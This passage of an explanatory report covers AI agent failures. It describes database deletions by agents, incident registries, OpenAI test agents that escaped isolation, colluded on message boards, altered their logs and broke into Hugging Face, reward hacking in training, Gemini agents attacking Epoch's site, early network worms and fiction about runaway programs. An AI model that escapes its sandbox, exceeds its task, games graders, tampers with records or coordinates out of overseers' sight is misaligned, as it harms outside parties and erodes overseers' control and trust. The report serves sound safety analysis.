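| The backups were in the same volume | Backups stored elsewhere, which the same token cannot delete |

Crane already had another kind of safeguard, written rules telling the agent not to guess or run destructive commands. But these rules could not block anything, and neither could the $2 million limit that Knight Capital never connected to its router. Wang and colleagues point out that a ban typed into a prompt reaches the agent through the same channel as its other instructions, so the agent weighs it against them. Replit's freeze on changes had the same weakness.

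A restricted token can enforce a dont-disturb constraint from outside the agent. Weld and Etzioni's agent needed information about which files mattered, but a server can reject deletion requests made with a restricted token even if the agent misidentifies what it is deleting. The owner still has to know what needs protecting. A token that blocks all changes to production also prevents the agent from making repairs there.

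Backups and delayed deletion serve a similar purpose to the restore constraint. Weld and Etzioni expected tidying up to be easy in software because most commands can be reversed, as uncompress reverses compress. A deletion can be reversed only if someone has kept a copy. The 48-hour delay would have been long enough for Crane, who contacted Railway within ten minutes. But the agent deleted the volume on a Friday afternoon, and a company closed for the weekend might not have noticed until Monday, after the delay had ended.

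Requiring a person's approval is the most obvious protection but perhaps the least dependable, because people who approve dozens of harmless requests a day tend to stop reading them. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. This makes most sense for a few irreversible actions, where requests are rare enough that people take them seriously.

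### What the Agent Incident Registry counts

A few well-publicised deletions don't show how common such failures are. Researchers have started collecting cases more systematically. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogue 487 events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They began with 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and merged the duplicates. They required each record to have a source they could retrieve and a quotation from it. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked them all but could see the first person's decisions, so the check was not independent.

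The registry separates events that hurt someone from demonstrations that an attack was possible. Of its 487 records, 92 describe events with no attacker, and 87 of those events did real harm. The PocketOS and Replit failures both caused harm without an attacker.

Judging by the registry's other counts, however, only 38 of the 92 records involve generative AI systems that took the action themselves, 34 of them with real harm. Another 44 involve physical machines, such as robots, that do not use generative AI. In the remaining 10, the AI did not act, for instance because a person acted on what it had written.

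Kumar and colleagues say that none of these numbers can give a failure rate. Nobody knows how many jobs AI agents attempted over the period. If they attempted a million, 38 failures would be one in about 26,000, and if they attempted a billion, one in about 26 million. The number of failures is also uncertain, since companies can keep them quiet. The high proportion of failures that did harm is equally unreliable, because harmless mistakes seldom become news.

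The totals also depend on who publishes. Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 24% involved real harm. That share rises to 31% without the largest source, one security researcher's website, and to 40% without the ten largest sources. Each incident counts as one record, whether it is an accident that affects one person or a campaign with thousands of victims.

### Autonomy and harm in the registry

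Real harm occurred in 8% of the registry's records about assistants, which respond to a user's requests, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. This difference does not necessarily mean that autonomy makes agents nearly seven times as dangerous.

The difference comes mainly from how the cases became public. Some records describe accidents and actual attacks, while others describe weaknesses that researchers reported to a company or demonstrated in a test, usually before anyone got hurt. The table separates the two kinds of record.

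| Type of system | Records | Share that are real events | Real events with harm | Reports and demonstrations with harm | All records with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 | 8% |
| Needs approval to act | 25 | 8% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 31% | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 56% | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 | 54% |

Most real events caused harm at every level of autonomy, but hardly any of the reports and demonstrations did. The last column rises mainly because real events make up a larger share of the records about autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues gave all four groups in the full registry the same mix of cases, the shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise.

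This does not show that autonomy is safe, either. Greater autonomy might cause more accidents per job, but that rate can't be calculated from a collection that omits the number of jobs. The groups are also small, and only two real events involved systems that need approval. Replit's agent counts as semi-autonomous because it was working on a task from a user but issued several commands without approval for each.

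The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. InjecAgent, a well-known test of AI agents, has 1,054 cases, each with an attacker's hidden instruction. An agent could pass them all and still delete a live database during routine maintenance. Kumar and colleagues suggest adding tests with unusual permissions, system states and recovery problems. They disclose a conflict of interest, as their employer sells security products for agents, but the gap is easy to verify by reading the test.

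### A taxonomy of failures between people and agents

The study by Wang and colleagues is broader. They searched the 3,754 records in two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, by product name, an "agentic" label and words in the title. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidate incidents. They excluded 255 that did not involve a deployed agent, caused no harm, or did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it, which left 695.

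A check of 280 records the search had not picked up found 23 that belonged. At that rate, the search missed about 230 in all, which is large compared with 695. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the missed records probably affect the counts more than the list of categories.

Two of the researchers described what went wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouped similar descriptions, and revised the groups more than sixteen times. They ended with 12 types of failure at three stages, and an incident can belong to several types. "High autonomy" in the table means the agent led the work while a person delegated, approved or watched.

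| Stage | Type of failure | Incidents | At high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the agent works | People do not know that it is an AI, or what its role is | 88 | 25 |
| | People cannot tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| | People cannot see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| | People cannot easily pause or limit it | 81 | 36 |
| | The agent goes beyond the task | 261 | 91 |
| When something goes wrong | Nobody notices the error in time | 152 | 38 |
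| | There is no time to step in | 60 | 54 |
| | An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 17 |
| | Nobody can repair the damage | 42 | 20 |
| Over a longer period | The agent's behaviour drifts | 56 | 13 |
| | Old permissions extend to new tasks | 44 | 28 |
| | People come to depend on the agent | 54 | 5 |

Nobody had time to step in at PocketOS, because the deletion took nine seconds and nobody knew it was coming. A director of alignment at Meta, by contrast, watched an OpenClaw agent delete emails from her inbox and repeatedly told it to stop, with no effect. She had to get to her computer to end the program, and by then more than 200 emails were gone. Google's Antigravity agent erased an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the data largely failed.

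All 12 types occurred at both low and high autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that how people deploy an agent, especially how much it does between human checks, often matters more than the model's ability. The PocketOS case fits this conclusion, because the same model with a narrower token could have made the same mistake without causing harm.

The evidence for the general claim is weaker. Only 242 of the 695 incidents involved high autonomy, and the collection includes chatbots, voice assistants and a driver-assistance system as well as programs that act alone. The researchers built the categories mostly from low-autonomy cases, so it is not very surprising that the rest fitted them. The high-autonomy cases are mostly recent, so differences between the two groups may partly reflect newer products. The taxonomy also excludes failures that occur entirely among agents, unless they affect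 people.

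## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

Failures among agents can also affect people who never dealt with them. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the isolation failed. Some agents also interfered with the records of their own actions.

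Most of what is known comes from OpenAI's technical report and a report by outsiders, both released that August. The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines what the agents wrote and did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### Tasks that no agent could do

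The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each task specifies a weakness in a program, which the agent must use to obtain a secret string called a flag. For the test, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards its products use to block such work, to find out the most its models could do.

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Each had its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not plan to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

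Many agents had received a task that was unintentionally impossible, for instance because the named weakness could not be exploited. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model.

These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Tasks that were very hard but possible may have had the same effect, since agents were more likely to join the discussion the harder their task was and the longer they could work on it. But an agent can finish a hard task, whereas a persistent agent with an impossible one keeps looking for another way until its budget runs out.

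### How isolated agents formed a group

The agents shared only an internal service that supplied them with software packages. An agent with an impossible task noticed signs of other agents there and left a message late on 8 July asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them took part.

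About ten hours after the first message, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget found the board. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer became the main organiser, giving out hundreds of assignments. The recipients often passed on parts of their assignments to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that led back to this organiser.

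The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could claim a resource, ask the others to hold off, or veto a plan. When the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file vanished, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file, and the owner later thanked the agent. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically, though at least one apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

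### What the group made possible

This was collusion in Hammond and colleagues' sense of the term, because the agents cooperated when people did not want them to. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it had run for a very long time.

One reason is that a discovery by any agent became available to all of them. As an invented example, suppose each agent has a 0.5% chance of finding a working password in a day. A single agent will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 700 agents succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or 97%. Only three or four agents would have a password if they could not communicate, whereas a message board would give one to all 700. The real search went much the same way. One agent asked on the board for Hugging Face credentials on 9 July, and another found some that had leaked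 onto the internet and posted them the next day.

The board also made it worthwhile for an agent to run experiments that ended its own run, because the others could learn from the result even if that agent could not. The organiser appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to try things that would probably make them fail their task. The recruiters could be insistent. One agent wanted to wait two hours but gave in when another agent pressed it to honour its commitment. A different agent still had a very large budget but agreed after reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". An early volunteer crashed permanently, and the others warned everyone not to repeat its test.

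These sacrifices were sensible by the agents' own logic. An agent with a 5% chance of passing gives up an average of 0.05 passes. If its experiment raises the chances of 700 others by a tenth of a percentage point each, the group gains an average of 0.7 passes. But the experiment is only worthwhile to the agent if it values the others' success, and its instructions had not told it to. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents using the others' work without contributing.

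It is less clear how much the break-in itself depended on the group. OpenAI attributes the main chain of steps to one instance of the research model, which suggests that a single agent with the right credentials could have carried out much of it alone. But Wijk and colleagues credit the two decisive steps, both on 11 July, to different agents. They also found that the first step raised the share of active agents taking part in the attack from about 20% to more than 90% within hours.

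The agents eventually ran commands in 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many of them, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended them, rather than a decision to stop the attack. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

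### Why the agents wanted to get in

The break-in was based on a mistake. Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting these flags.

But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag in an unintended way. They therefore tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, hoping to find clues in private files at Hugging Face. More than a thousand agents failed to correct this error, probably because nearly all of them ran on the same model and relied on the same paper, so they tended to make the same mistakes.

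Wijk and colleagues studied 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. They had an AI system label the reasons these agents gave in their reasoning text, the notes a model writes before it acts. Most agents gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or transcripts of earlier attempts | 89 |
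| Computing resources or credentials to share | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program named in their task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or transcripts. These labels are rough because the two reasons overlap and the investigators had no time to check them carefully. OpenAI's report nevertheless describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. The newsletter Platformer had believed something similar but corrected itself after reading the investigation. The difference matters for prevention because better protection for the answers would not have discouraged agents looking for information about the scoring.

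Reasoning text written before an action is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's later confession, though it can still leave out what influenced the model.

Many agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their task. One explained why it was carrying on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this manipulation of a real person. The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human to what the others were doing, and none did.

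### How training encouraged cheating and messages

OpenAI traces this behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and an automatic grader rewards the successful attempts. The training then makes whatever the model did in those attempts more likely. If the grader cannot recognise cheating, it rewards that too. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received the reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no function for this. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, and the grader rewarded that as well.

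Impossible tasks are especially harmful in training. Suppose a model attempts one 1,000 times, failing honestly 998 times and succeeding twice by cheating. Only the two successes earn a reward, so training can only make cheating more common. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks but has so many tasks that it finds it hard to ensure each one is solvable. When it reviewed the research model's training runs, it found that cheating and attempts to probe the computer systems around the task had both become more frequent as the runs went on.

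The agents' habit of leaving messages also began in training. OpenAI teaches its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool, and believes they carried this behaviour over to situations without the tool. On 12 May an agent that could not reach a file it needed left the note "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing on data, rose sharply.

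This explanation fits the order of events, but OpenAI put it together afterwards from its own records, and the outside investigation did not cover training.

### The alerts before the break-in

OpenAI staff had warnings, as staff at Knight Capital did. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning inside the research network. The staff who investigated traced the scanning to an earlier run of ExploitGym and found that the agents had made a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

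A week later, on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the package service and took it down. Staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, closed the routes they knew about and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet by another route and started a new board. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the first board. The repair therefore fixed particular security holes without addressing the fact that agents had learned to look for them.

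Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its data had been affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents interfering with OpenAI's own systems. Staff investigated, stopped the test, and on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and made the incident public on 21 July.

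By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. It also removed the package service from the agents' environment and began adding a second, independent layer of network isolation for risky work. Automatic monitors now read models' reasoning text during training and tests, and OpenAI is extending them to every model that can use tools.

The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI says the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is probably true, but OpenAI tuned them knowing what to look for. An earlier alert also helps only if the person who receives it stops the test.

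### What the investigators could not check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. They had agreed not to examine the training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. They also did not look into whether the agents would have done anything worse or whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere.

They could not run the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They relied on about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. OpenAI supplied all of this material and could remove non-public information from their report. They write that, apart from the removals they point out, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

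Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read most of the material and write over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators cannot rule out that it misled them. The number of messages is fairly reliable because it comes from counting entries, but the findings about motives depend much more on the model's judgment.

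The two reports also disagree about whether the records were altered. OpenAI writes that none of the interference it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the alterations looked like small tests.

### Gemini agents on Epoch AI's website

In October 2026 the AI safety company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave an impossible task to agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It asked them for the official answers to problems that did not exist. The problems supposedly belonged to FrontierMath, a mathematics test created by the research organisation Epoch AI. The instructions repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up.

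TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that on 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch's live website for administrators' passwords and confidential test logs. Epoch noticed and set up a decoy and a hotline where the agents could write to its staff. In three hours the agents sent the decoy 36,411 requests, more than three a second. They also sent 487 messages to the hotline, sometimes posing as Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs found out from the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

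The two organisations moved the tests to a copy of the site, but agents returned to the real one several times as Trajectory Labs blocked one route after another. The agents also set up a message board and exchanged methods. Epoch later agreed to further tests on its live site, which received another 65,000 requests. Trajectory Labs suspended all the tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs has admitted it should have got Epoch's permission before the first test.

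These figures are less certain than their precision suggests. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* gives 80 agents, which would halve the rate per agent. The press accounts also seem to come from one BleepingComputer article of 16 November, which AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* cites, so their agreement on the other numbers does not independently confirm them. Epoch relies on Trajectory Labs to identify the model the agents used and has not verified it.

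If the accounts are broadly right, Gemini agents with their built-in protections switched on also attempted break-ins and formed a group, so the July behaviour was not limited to one OpenAI research model. But the episode does not establish that an impossible task is enough to cause this behaviour, because OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent and Trajectory Labs demanded persistence in its instructions. Without that demand, the agents might have reported that the problems did not exist. Running the same test with and without the demand would help to separate its effect from that of the impossible task.

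### Other sites the agents used

OpenAI's agents had been active on more websites than the company first reported. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents roughly 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. They were working on a timed web research task and used the wiki to trade answers. The researchers believe this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The task seems to have been at least partly solvable, so agents may form such groups merely because sharing answers is quicker. Volunteers found more sites within days, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

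Engineers at the start-up Parse found nearly a million shortened web links that the agents had created between 9 and 13 July to help with the attack. According to DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*, OpenAI replied that the findings were consistent with its own investigation, and that checking every case and notifying those affected would take months.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites and reported its findings in *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026). Agents that it believed belonged to OpenAI had made edits without the approval that bots need. Nearly all the edits were in test areas that ordinary readers do not see, but a few may have been attempts to misuse a citation tool. The agents also made millions of requests for data, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one service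 in May. The foundation found no sign that the agents had broken into its systems or used them to coordinate. As in the matplotlib episode, the people affected had to work out for themselves whose agents these were.

444's *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni* (2026) reports that the research group Transluce found failed attempts to break into a Canadian and a US government website. The methods resembled ones that researchers had previously attributed to OpenAI's agents, but Transluce was not confident enough to attribute these attempts to them.

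### Loss of control or poor engineering

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* argues that people are losing control of AI agents. It accepts that Hugging Face and its customers suffered no major damage, but says a bank or hospital with weaker security might have fared much worse. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

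The same facts also suggest that the test was badly run. Many of the agents shared one set of credentials and one package service, at least a fifth of their tasks had never been solved by any model, and staff let the test continue after an alert. Fortune (2026) concludes that all companies should rethink how they secure their agents, and notes that OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were behind the attack.

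A faulty test environment explains how agents get out, but OpenAI's account of the training better explains what its agents did next. In May 2026, the testing company Irregular was evaluating Google's Gemini when the model got into the systems of three outside companies. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that a bug in the test environment had given it internet access, which seems to support the engineering explanation. Google says that the model took the sites for part of the test and stopped in all three cases, whereas OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds and carried on.

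"Loss of control" is still too strong a description of what happened in July, because OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June and did stop it soon after they looked into the alert of 19 July. They had a working kill switch but, like Knight Capital, lacked a good rule for when to use it.

Better engineering alone may not be enough when agents are persistent and numerous. A defender has to close every route because a group of agents needs to find only one. OpenAI reports from preliminary experiments that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. If 1,000 of 20,000 agents would otherwise do so, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 10, and any one of them could post a stolen password where all the others could read it.

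## Fiction about runaway programs and the worm experiments

Novelists were writing about programs that spread through a network and resist removal decades before OpenAI's test agents formed their group. In John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), a fugitive named Nick Haflinger releases a "tapeworm", a program that copies itself from computer to computer and replaces any part that someone deletes. It publishes secrets kept by governments and companies. Haflinger intends this, but he admits that he no longer knows everything the worm contains, because it adds to itself as it spreads.

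### The worm at Xerox

Researchers soon used the name for real programs. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, where more than 100 Alto computers were on a local network. At night, most of them only tested their own memory. Shoch and Hupp wanted to use the idle machines together as one large computer.

Their worm consisted of segments, each running on a different machine. A segment queried machines one at a time to find an idle one, then sent it a request to restart and a copy of the program. The segment could not force a machine to accept. The worm also contained no code for writing to a disk, so it could not damage files on a disk that someone had left in the drive.

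A worm's segments regularly sent reports to one another. If one stopped reporting, the others assumed it had failed and assigned one segment to find a replacement. With n segments, each round of reports took n(n − 1) messages, which is 6 for three segments and 9,900 for a hundred. The method worked well for many of the worms because three or four machines were enough for them to survive the loss of one. One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another was an alarm clock that telephoned people and still rang if a machine failed. A third loaded a test program onto as many as 120 machines to find faulty network connections.

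Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight as a test and found dozens of machines crashed in the morning. When someone restarted one, its memory test ran briefly before the worm took over the machine and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp guessed that a copy of the program had been corrupted while being copied between machines, so it crashed wherever it started. Each crash left the worm a segment short, so its repair rule made it try the next machine. If each failed attempt took five minutes, a single surviving segment could crash 100 machines in a little over eight hours.

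The building was large, nobody knew which machines still held working segments, and some of the rooms were locked. But Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop because of what they call "an ill-formed but very real concern" about such an event. A separate control program sent a special packet across the network to stop every segment, whatever it was doing. The worm stopped, leaving 100 dead machines.

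This failure required neither malice nor intelligence. The repair rule that was meant to make the worm reliable also spread the damage, much as retries do in an overloaded cloud service. A broken connection could have a similar effect. If someone unplugged the link between the two halves of a two-segment worm, each segment treated the other as lost and replaced it, so there were two worms when the link came back.

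Shoch and Hupp responded by having the segments exchange and check more information. A segment that kept missing reports now shut itself down, on the assumption that it was the cause of the trouble. They also wrote a "worm watcher", an early circuit breaker that could shrink or stop any worm that grew past a limit. After the test period the worms ran without faults until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

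The novel influenced this work less than the name suggests. Shoch and Hupp had also compared their idea to *The Blob*, a horror film about a growing lump of jelly, and they credit a colleague with pointing out Brunner's book when they first experimented with such programs. Programs that moved between computers also predated the novel. In the early 1970s, a demonstration program called Creeper did this on the Arpanet, the internet's predecessor. A later version sometimes copied itself, and a program called Reaper moved through the network logging the copies out.

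### The 1988 Internet worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that had no emergency stop. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* calls it the first major network-wide attack on computer systems. The internet then had about 60,000 computers (Eichin and Rochlis, *With Microscope and Tweezers*, 1989).

The worm broke in through flaws in a mail program and in a program for looking up other users. It also guessed passwords and used logins that some machines accepted from one another without a password. *The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989) reports that some sites found it had quickly broken more than half of their passwords. The worm spread to thousands of machines. The usual figure is 6,000, but the programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris's, has said that this came from someone's guess that the worm had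 reached a tenth of the internet.

The worm did harm by infecting the same machines again and again until they had no capacity left for anything else, though it did not delete files. Morris had foreseen repeated infection and made the worm check whether each machine already had a copy. He also worried that administrators would defeat the worm by programming their machines to return a false yes. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, citing court documents, reports that he therefore had it copy itself anyway every seventh time the response was yes.

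Even if only one attempt in seven succeeds, the number of copies grows exponentially, because every new copy also tries to infect other machines. Suppose every machine already holds one copy and each copy makes seven attempts an hour. On average, one of the seven adds a copy, so the number of copies doubles every hour. More generally, if each copy makes *a* attempts an hour and one in *k* succeeds, the average machine holds (1 + a/k)ᵗ copies after *t* hours.

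| Hours | Copies per machine, one in 7 | One in 70 | One in 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.3 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.8 | 1.06 |
| 9 | 512 | 2.4 | 1.09 |

Without any check, the number of copies would multiply by eight every hour, so Morris's rule delayed the overload very little. The rate of seven attempts an hour is invented, and in practice the growth slowed as the machines slowed down. Spafford writes that some machines became too loaded to process anything, and that others failed completely when they ran out of memory or room for new processes.

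By 5 a.m. the next day, researchers at Berkeley had worked out interim steps to halt the worm. They published them over the network, but many sites had disconnected to protect themselves, which slowed the spread of the fix. According to the appeals court that later heard Morris's case, he and a friend also sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late. Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez warn in *Is AI becoming feral?* that attempts to control a technology that has escaped its makers can intensify the danger. The disconnections in 1988 were a mild example of this.

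Morris broke into the computers deliberately but did not mean to overload them. A jury convicted him in 1990, and the appeals court upheld the verdict the next year. It held that prosecutors had to prove he meant to access the computers without authorisation, but not that he meant to cause the damage.

### What goes wrong in later stories

Later writers have proposed other ways for programs to get out of hand. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), an inventor sets up companies that consist only of software and own one another. They exist to trade, hold property and sue, as ordinary companies do. Over several decades, automated business develops into "Economics 2.0", a system that allocates resources far better than people can and in which nobody with an unmodified human mind can take part. The beings that run it then dismantle the inner planets to build computers from them. Doing this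 takes vastly superhuman intelligence but no hatred of people, who no longer matter to the economy.

The program in Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* (2006) is much less clever, consisting mostly of rules triggered by news reports or people's actions. Matthew Sobol, a dying game designer, writes it to start work when it finds news of his death online. It then kills two of his programmers, recruits followers through online games and takes over companies' networks, threatening to destroy their data if they remove it. Sobol intends the harm, so this is deliberate misuse, but because he is dead, nobody can arrest him or persuade him to stop the program, and he left no kill switch.

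Robert Harris's *The Fear Index* (2011) is closer to this report's subject. Alexander Hoffmann, a physicist who runs a hedge fund in Geneva, builds a program called VIXAL-4 to make money by predicting how frightened investors will behave. It learns from its results and begins to arrange frightening events, some of them aimed at Hoffmann. It also abandons the trades meant to limit its risk. The climax comes on 6 May 2010, when VIXAL-4 profits from the real crash of that day. The program follows its instruction to make money without any obvious malice, but the plot requires it to understand and manipulate people better than any program could in 2010. Harris also puts a mastermind behind the crash, which the real one did not have.

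The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote his "Production Web" story, which appears in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), to make an argument. In the story, companies buy software to do managers' work and instruct it to raise output or profit. The most automated companies work faster and prefer to deal with one another, so they outgrow the rest. Boards find it harder and harder to tell what their companies are doing. Eventually the companies use up things people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water, and by then people depend on them too much to shut them down.

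In this story, automated companies can take over most of the economy without anyone deciding to hand it over. If they start with 10% of output and grow by 10% a year while other companies grow by 3%, they have 29% after 20 years and 75% after 50. The programs managing them need roughly human ability but no malice, because the harm comes from competition. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objected in the discussion of Critch's post that programs which truly served their owners would warn them in time and help them agree on limits. If so, the story also requires the programs to be faulty. Critch's best answer is that a warning doesn't help much when any company that slows down alone loses its business, as fishing fleets have often found.

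The most recent of these stories depends least on intelligent software. Gideon Lichfield (2025), in *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, describes a "Great Agentic Cascade of July 2028" in which hundreds of people die. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, reposted the column on his website because it discusses a book he wrote with Nathan Sanders. Schneier on Security's *News in the Category "Rewiring Democracy"* lists Lichfield as the author and Bloomberg as the publisher, and dates the column 24 November 2025. Penguin Random House's sales page for the book, *Rewiring Democracy*, also credits Bloomberg with a passage from the column.

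Lichfield's agents have different owners and ordinary jobs, such as keeping a website running or defending a data centre. Each does what it is meant to do, and the disaster comes entirely from their responses to one another.

### What a story can support

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected to arguing from stories like these. An event is evidence for a claim only if it would be less likely if the claim were false. Novelists write about runaway programs because readers enjoy such stories, and they would do so whether or not the programs were a danger. Someone who put the danger at 10% before reading *The Fear Index* should still put it at 10% afterwards.

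Fiction does change readers' minds. Yudkowsky argues that a discussion which opens with *The Terminator* stays close to it, even when everyone agrees that the film is invented, because people adjust too little from their starting point. Detail adds to the problem, because a story with more steps feels more convincing even though each added step can only make the whole less likely. If a disaster needs five things to happen in turn, and each has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all five is about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%.

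Other critics worry about the stories' effect on public debate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* calls it a scandal that the 1990s dream of a "Singularity", a sudden leap to superhuman AI, still shapes the debate, and adds that many founders and funders of today's AI companies believed in it. Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* (2026) argues that apocalyptic stories distract from the harm AI already does and from proven ways of dealing with it.

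Lichfield partly agrees, because he thinks the familiar story of a malign superintelligence has left people unable to picture a failure among ordinary agents. His remedy is to tell a different story. *Slopworld 2035* takes the same approach, describing how AI that is dumber than people could still ruin the world through hype, greed and overconfidence. It separates the story from the trends behind it and calls the outcome very unlikely.

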